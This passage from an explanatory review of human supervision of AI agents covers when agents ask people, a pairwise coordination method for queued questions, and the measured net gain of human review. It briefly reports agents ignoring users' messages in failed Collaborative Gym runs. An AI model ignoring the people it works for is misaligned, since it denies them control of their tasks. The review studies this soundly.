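The agent in the second row saves only 0.05, or just over 1%, by asking first. In this example, the switch also happens only if *p* is between 0.42 and 0.525. But in further calculations with repeated searches, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

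Asking early is also worthwhile only because the agent can keep searching and withdraw the question. If asking meant giving up the search, the agent in the second row should search first. Many people would find a message that disappears before they read it less annoying than one they no longer need to answer, though both count as full interruptions in the model.

### Which question should come first?

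A simple way to manage the queue is to score each question by its urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere, and have the developer answer the highest-scoring one. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal if it uses only the situation of the agent asking.

The proof uses three tasks, which could belong to the shop. The checkout change is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period and a 75% chance that a search finds the answer. The refund feature has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance. The sales report has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the developer has the answer. The developer is always available, the agents have no independent work, and searches and questions cost almost nothing.

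| Agents waiting | Answer checkout first | Answer refunds first | Answer report first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout and refunds | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| All three | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With two agents, the developer should answer the urgent checkout question first. With three, answering it first would probably leave the other two agents waiting, because the refund agent is unlikely to find its own answer. If the developer answers the refund question first, the checkout agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, and only the report agent will still be waiting.

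The checkout and refund tasks are the same in both cases, so a score based on each task alone would rank them in the same order. The loss would be less than 1% from the first mistake and about 4% from the second, so a simple score can be good enough for a short queue, even though it can't be perfect.

### Pricing the delay between pairs

Finding the best decision for all the agents together quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations multiplies with each new task. Wang and colleagues' *Pairwise Coordination Policy* (PCP) solves smaller problems exactly and combines them. First it calculates *V*ᵢ, the lowest expected cost of task *i* if its agent had a person to itself. Then it calculates *V*ᵢⱼ, the lowest cost of tasks *i* and *j* if their agents share one person. The difference,

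Δᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢⱼ − *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ,

is the price of sharing. Suppose two agents have no work left and can get their answers only from the developer, who is available half the time. If their delay costs are 4 and 1, the developer should answer the first one first. The second then waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2.

PCP estimates the future cost of the whole group by adding up all the single-task costs and pairwise prices. In each period, it adds each possible plan's immediate cost to the estimated cost of what would follow and picks the plan with the lowest total. It then repeats the calculation using the observed outcome.

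The researchers tested PCP on 864 invented groups of three or four tasks, small enough to work out the optimal cost exactly:

| Rule | Average cost above optimal | Largest cost above optimal |
|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| The same method without pairwise prices | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
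| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

PCP's cost was on average 18–31% lower than that of the three simple rules, but most of that gain doesn't come from coordinating pairs. The method without pairwise prices already weighs searching against asking for each agent, and PCP improves on it by only 1.1% on average. The simple rules are also weak baselines, since two of them never search, however low the cost of searching.

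Coordination matters more for larger groups. In simulations, the average saving from the pairwise prices grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Few people run 48 agents, so for most users coordination would matter much less than each agent choosing well between searching and asking.

In a trial with real language models, GPT-6.1 Sol played purchasing agents that had to choose a supplier without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date, and a script played the manager. When the manager was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, PCP cost 11.2% less on average than the method without pairwise prices. When the manager was always available and searches were just as expensive, the two methods cost the same. The 11.2% comes from ten groups of tasks with widely varying results, but it is close to the 9.4% that the model predicted.

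Each search cost 1.5 and at first had a 24% chance of success. For an agent that has finished its other work, success saves 0.5 for the answer and an average of four periods of waiting, so a search is worth 0.24 × 4.5, or 1.08, which is less than it costs. If another agent is waiting behind it, success also saves that agent four periods. The search is then worth 0.24 × 8.5, or 2.04, which is more than it costs, but an agent that considers only its own task would miss this.

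### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that every answer is correct, whether it comes from the person or the records, and that the agent never acts on a guess. In the purchasing trial, the agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the delivery date, but the researchers had designed the documents to make this possible. In Ask2Decide, by contrast, the records often looked complete but were out of date. If the checkout agent finds last year's discount policy, PCP treats the matter as settled and withdraws the question. Because PCP tends to replace questions with searches when the person is busy, bad records could make it worse than a rule of simply asking the person.

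Allowing guesses would also change the decision, since a wrong guess is sometimes easy to correct. Wang and colleagues leave this choice between preventing and repairing errors to future work. In their model, every agent has also already identified exactly what it is missing, which was the hardest step in many of the earlier experiments.

PCP needs the values of *p*, α and *a*, which a company would have to estimate. The researchers gave it wrong values on 144 of the four-task groups, for example by halving *p*. Its average cost stayed within 0.74% of optimal, but in the worst group its cost was more than 10% above optimal. When the value for how often the person was available was too low, PCP did slightly worse on average than the method without pairwise prices, because it overestimated the cost of joining the queue.

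Real availability is also less regular than the model's. People often sit down, answer several questions and then leave for a meeting, so it would help to have all the questions ready when they return. In the model, the person's presence in one period is independent of their presence in the next, and they answer at most one question per period.

The last assumption, a central controller, may be the hardest to meet. A developer might use Claude Code for the refund feature, Codex for the sales report and a third company's agent for customer emails. Unless something connects these agents, none has access to the others' questions. Even the method without pairwise prices used a controller to choose which question the person answered, so separate products could do worse than its results suggest.

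### Which parts of a case need a person

PCP decides which question a person should answer next. Other methods aim to reduce the work that reaches the queue. *Learning to defer*, for example, trains software to choose which whole cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which an AI system assesses every part of every case, and a rule selects a few parts for a person to judge as well.

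The rule favours a part if human judgment of it varies in ways the AI's score can't predict, and if that variation affects the outcome. In its simplest form, the value of asking a person about part *j* is

βⱼ² × (variance in the human judgment that the AI scores leave unexplained),

where βⱼ measures how strongly this unexplained part predicts the outcome. Suppose an AI system scores the clarity of every research paper two points too high but ranks the papers as people do. Software can subtract the two points, so a human opinion on clarity adds nothing. If the system gives almost every paper the same score for evidence while people's scores differ widely, a human opinion adds a lot. With a β of 0.3 and an unexplained variance of 4, asking about evidence is worth 0.36. Originality might have a higher β of 0.5 but an unexplained variance of 1, which makes it worth 0.25, so the person should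 look at the evidence first.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and divided each review into ten aspects. When the software used only AI scores from GPT-5-mini, its prediction of the average reviewer score was off by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. The error fell to 0.481 with human judgments on all ten aspects, and to 0.475 with the AI scores plus human judgments on the best three. Picking aspects only by how strongly they predicted the outcome often did worse than picking at random.

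The three aspects were evidence, originality and significance for every paper. An editor could therefore have used that fixed list and done equally well, at least on these papers, although the formula was useful for finding it.

These results are probably too favourable, because a language model extracted the human judgments from the same reviews that the scores came from. When the researchers predicted the other reviewers' scores instead, judgments on three aspects still gave 89–95% of the improvement available from all ten. But no reviewer worked this way, and someone who judges only three aspects may still have to read the whole paper. The researchers make no claim about time saved.

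A supervisor of many agents could try the same approach on finished code, with a model assessing every aspect of a change and the developer judging only a few. But the rule can't measure the value of a check that past reviewers rarely mentioned. Only 2–4% of the ICLR reviews discussed ethics, so the rule never selected it. It could leave the security of the shop's payment code off the developer's list for the same reason. Tan and colleagues recommend choosing such aspects in advance and always having a person judge them. For ethics, this took one extra human judgment per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

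## How much human involvement improves results overall

Involving a person in an agent's work is worthwhile if the two together do better than either would alone, or do as well with less effort. Few studies measure how well the person, the agent and the two together perform, as well as the effort each requires.

### What to compare

Suppose the shop's developer wants to know whether supervising the coding agent is worthwhile. A fair test would split many features of similar difficulty among the agent alone, a developer alone and the two together. It would record how many features work and how many minutes the developer spends, including time watching runs that turn out to be fine.

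A person and an agent working together can outperform the agent alone and still do worse than the person alone. For example, an agent might get 50% of features right, a developer 90% and the pair 75%. The pair could still be the better choice if it takes ten minutes of the developer's time per feature instead of three hours.

The developer may also improve the result simply by knowing the refund policy. To separate that effect from the value of supervision, the test needs another group in which the agent works alone but has the policy in its instructions from the start.

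### A simple formula for the net gain

A person can rescue a run that would have failed, but can also spoil one that would have succeeded. Let *s* be the agent's success rate alone. Let *d* be the chance that a person intervenes in a failing run, and *r* the chance that this repairs it. Let *f* be the chance that a person disturbs a good run, and *h* the chance that this ruins it. The change in the success rate is then

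net gain = (1 − *s*) × *d* × *r* − *s* × *f* × *h*.

For example, a fairly careful supervisor who notices 40% of failures and rarely does harm might have *d* = 0.4, *r* = 0.75, *f* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.2. These numbers are invented.

| Agent's success alone | Runs rescued, per 100 | Runs ruined, per 100 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.0 | 1.0 | +14.0 points |
| 70% | 9.0 | 1.4 | +7.6 points |
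| 90% | 3.0 | 1.8 | +1.2 points |
| 95% | 1.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 points |

The same supervisor helps less as the agent improves, because there are fewer failures to repair and more successful runs to spoil. The gain reaches zero when *s* = *dr* / (*dr* + *fh*), which is about 94% here.

Supervision stops being worthwhile well before that once the developer's time is counted. Suppose watching a run takes 5 minutes and intervening takes another 10. With an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, the developer intervenes in 19 of 100 runs and spends 690 minutes to gain 7.6 working features, or about an hour and a half for each. With an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the developer spends 630 minutes to gain 1.2 features, or almost nine hours for each. If the developer can build a feature by hand in three hours, supervising the better agent takes more time than it saves.

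Nobody has measured all four of the supervisor's numbers in one experiment, but some earlier results indicate their rough size. The people who reviewed code with silent defects recognised 30 of 71 and fixed 26 of those, so *d* was about 0.42 and *r* about 0.87. The harm can be much larger than in the illustration, where *f* × *h* was 0.02. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, success on the alarm task was 95% without human involvement and 75% among people who could edit the correct plan, which implies that *f* × *h* was at least 0.21. HiL-Bench can't show such harm because its agents almost never succeed without help.

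Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give some indication of how high *d* could be. They had Claude read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A person who read everything carefully could therefore have caught many of these errors, though no person tried. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to repair only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

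The four numbers are fixed in the formula, but *d* probably falls as agents improve, because the remaining errors are harder to spot and people check less. The formula also gives every failure the same weight. An approval gate that slightly lowers the success rate can still be worth having if it prevents the agent from deleting the shop's orders.

### What simulated users add

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested their browser agent on GAIA, a set of questions that can require searching the web, reading files and writing code. They ran the tests in April and May 2025, using GPT-4o for the agents. The system answered 30.3% of 162 questions correctly on its own. They then added a simulated user who commented on the plan, replied if the agent asked for help, and gave an answer if the agent had none.

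| Who plays the user | Correct answers | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | – |
| o4-mini, a stronger model than GPT-4o on many tasks | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o, with a written method for solving each question | 51.9% | 10% |

The gain with o4-mini comes from using a better model. Magentic-UI scored 42.5% on GAIA's separate set of test questions when it ran on o4-mini throughout, with no user. The two sets of questions differ, so the nearly identical scores are partly luck, but they suggest that a company could get much the same improvement by upgrading the agent's model.

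The agent asked o4-mini for help on only about seven questions, but the number of correct answers rose by 20. At least 13 of the extra correct answers must have come from comments on the plan, from answers that the simulated user itself provided, or from chance. The low rate of requests understates how much help the agent received.

The same model played both the user and the agents, so the gain with the written methods comes from extra information. People wrote these methods and often included the answer. The researchers tuned the simulated user's instructions to stop it from revealing answers, but it still revealed them in 6% of the tasks where the agent gave the final answer. It also gave the final answer itself on 18% of all questions, or about 29. The total gain was 35 correct answers, so the simulated user may have replaced the agent's work more than it improved it.

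Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real users can step in at any time, not only when asked. That would be reasonable if real users knew as much as the simulated user in the study, but someone who asks an agent a difficult question rarely has a written method for answering it, as the simulated user did.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel et al., 2024) also gave a simulated user information that the agent lacked. The agents planned trips, wrote related-work sections for research papers and analysed tables of data. The user and the agent shared an editor, and either could act or send a message at any time. The best type of agent decided at each point whether to act, message the user or wait.

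Agents working with a simulated user usually did better work when they finished, but they often finished fewer tasks within the 30-step limit. The published quality scores cover only finished work. The last column below counts the GPT-4o agent's unfinished work as zero.

| Task | Finished, alone → with user | Quality if finished | Quality over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 87.3% → 73.5% | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.49 |
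| Related work | 96.0% → 97.0% | 0.58 → 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.64 |
| Data analysis | 99.1% → 89.1% | 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.39 |

The study tested four models on each of the three tasks. By this stricter measure, having a user improved the result in only five of the 12 combinations, and in none of the four for data analysis. In failed runs, the most common problem was that the agent ignored the user's messages. A step limit exaggerates the harm, since a real user could let the agent continue, but the extra steps would still take time.

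### What real people add

Shao and colleagues then had 99 people work with the GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, all of which produced a finished result. In 86% of the trip-planning sessions, 74% of the data-analysis sessions and 66% of the related-work sessions, people preferred the joint result to what an agent had produced alone from the same request.

Some of this gain also comes from information, because the agent working alone had only the original request, while users could mention a city they wanted to see or a paper they wanted to cite. The traveller is the right person to judge a holiday plan, but users were comparing results they had helped to make with results they hadn't, which probably favoured the joint ones. The study had no group of people working without an agent, so it can't show whether the help was worth their time.

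*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, January 2025) did test people working alone. CowPilot is a browser extension that shows each action the agent proposes, waits up to five seconds, and carries it out unless the user objects. The user can take over at any point and hand control back later. The paper compares results on 27 tasks from WebArena, which uses working copies of websites such as shops and forums.

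| Who did the tasks | Correct | Person's steps per task | Agent's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 0 | 7.0 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 | 0 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Person with Llama | 81% | 4.2 | 4.8 |

This is the clearest evidence that human judgment improves results, because the people who intervened were not given hidden facts or a solution. They stepped in when the agent repeated an action that didn't work or made an obvious mistake, such as opening the "Customers" page to look for an order. Assuming they never caused a successful run to fail, they rescued about 90% of the runs in which GPT-4o would have failed, compared with only 30% for the supervisor in the illustration above.

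But the people who worked with the agents were three of the paper's authors, who knew the tool well and presumably paid close attention. A person and an agent together also did only slightly better than a person alone, by about five of 81 attempts if each of the three did every task.

The figures also don't show that the agent saved time. With GPT-4o, the person took only 1.1 steps per task, but also had to watch the agent take 6.4 steps, with up to five seconds to consider each one. Clicking through ten steps alone might be just as quick. To save time, the person would have to stop watching the agent, and would then probably catch fewer errors.

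With the weaker Llama model, a person and an agent working together did worse than a person alone, although the person took fewer than half as many steps as when working alone. A study that compared the pair only with the agent alone would have reported an improvement from 4% to 81%.

### When the combination does worse than its better half

Results like the one with Llama are common in research on people and AI. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

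Combining people with an AI system tended to produce better results than either alone when people were better than the system to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the system was better. Combinations performed worse on tasks that involved making a decision, such as whether an image is fake, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

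The formula helps explain why a weaker partner does harm. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time and a person 70% of the time, and the person overrules the system in 20% of cases without being able to tell which ones are wrong. Then *d* and *f* are both 0.2, *r* is 0.7 and *h* is 0.3. The person corrects 1.4 cases in 100 and introduces errors in 5.4, so accuracy falls by 4 points. If the system were right only 60% of the time, the same person would raise accuracy by 2 points. A person who overrules at random brings the result closer to their own accuracy. The combined accuracy can exceed both the system's and the person's only if the person overrules the system mainly when it is wrong.

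The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so nearly all predate agents built on language models. In many, a person saw a recommendation and made a single decision. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge the many negative results and attribute them to people relying too much or too little on AI. But they argue that agents are different because their tasks are longer and their actions can have irreversible effects. Long tasks give a person more chances to help, but also more to read and more chances to interfere, so they don't guarantee a better outcome.

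The studies of agents fit the general pattern fairly well. On CowPilot's tasks, people alone did better than GPT-4o alone, and the two together did better than either. Two of the three tasks in *Collaborative Gym* involved writing something to suit a particular user, where people have most to contribute. The pairing with Llama is an exception, because the person was far better than the agent but did worse with it than without it.

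### How much review a reliability target takes

A company may care less about the average gain than about reaching a certain standard with as little human review as possible. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, Scale AI, September 2026) measures this for agents that audit medical records, answering questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent states its confidence with each answer, and a clinician reviews the case if that confidence is below a set threshold. Otherwise the answer stands.

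Let *c* be the share of answers accepted without review, *a* the accuracy of those answers, and *a*ₕ the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *a*ₕ.

The researchers tested 16 systems on 750 cases, using half of the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to check it. A system passed if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability in the second half reached the target, which was 76% in the main comparison.

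| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of answers accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The third row follows from the others and the formula. The two systems are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review because its confidence predicts its errors less well. If accuracy was the same in both halves, Sonnet 5's threshold sent about 58% of its wrong answers (*d* in the net-gain formula) and 19% of its right ones (*f*) to a clinician, while GPT-5.4's sent about 51% and 35%. An agent can therefore make its supervisor more effective by indicating where it is likely to be wrong.

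No clinicians took part in the review, so the researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up correct, regardless of which cases were reviewed. Real reviewers might do worse, since cases that leave an agent unsure may also be hard for people. The target would still be met if reviewers got about 68% of these cases right for Sonnet 5 and about 81% for GPT-5.4.

The ten-point difference in review rates is also less precise than it looks. Both systems ended up well above the target, partly because the researchers added a safety margin and partly because each agent used only certain confidence values, which limited the possible thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a clinician. Qwen 3.7 Plus needed clinicians to review 61.9% of cases and MiniMax M3 only 33.9%, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence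 was a better guide to whether it was right. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

The share of cases that need human review rises quickly with the target. At a target of 85%, it was more than 90% for every system. This is largely because reviewers were assumed to succeed 90% of the time, which equals the target plus the five-point margin. Still, review can't make a system more reliable than its reviewers unless the agent does better than they do on the cases it handles alone.

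### How the baseline is moving

*Magentic-UI*, *Collaborative Gym* and *CowPilot* all used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gains they report therefore came from helping agents that failed often, and newer agents fail less.

OpenAI publishes figures on how often its own researchers' agents succeed without help, most recently in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the following estimates, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person.

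| Length of task for a person | Completed without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone. The figures probably also understate *s*, because a run in which somebody intervened doesn't count as unaided, even if it would have succeeded anyway. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an independent assessment from METR in the same month, also concludes that models are quickly getting better at this kind of work and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

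OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) found that more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. People also intervene to add a preference or change the request, so this doesn't mean that more than half would have failed without intervention.

If unaided success rose from 23% to 46% over seven months, the net gain from the hypothetical supervisor in the first table would fall by about a third, from 22.6 points to 15.3. Supervision would still be well worth considering for these tasks.

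The type of work matters even more than the month. Between August and mid-October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The same supervisor would add 4.7 points to the success rate in monitoring and 22 points in coding. A company that measures only an average success rate could easily assign its people to tasks where they help less.
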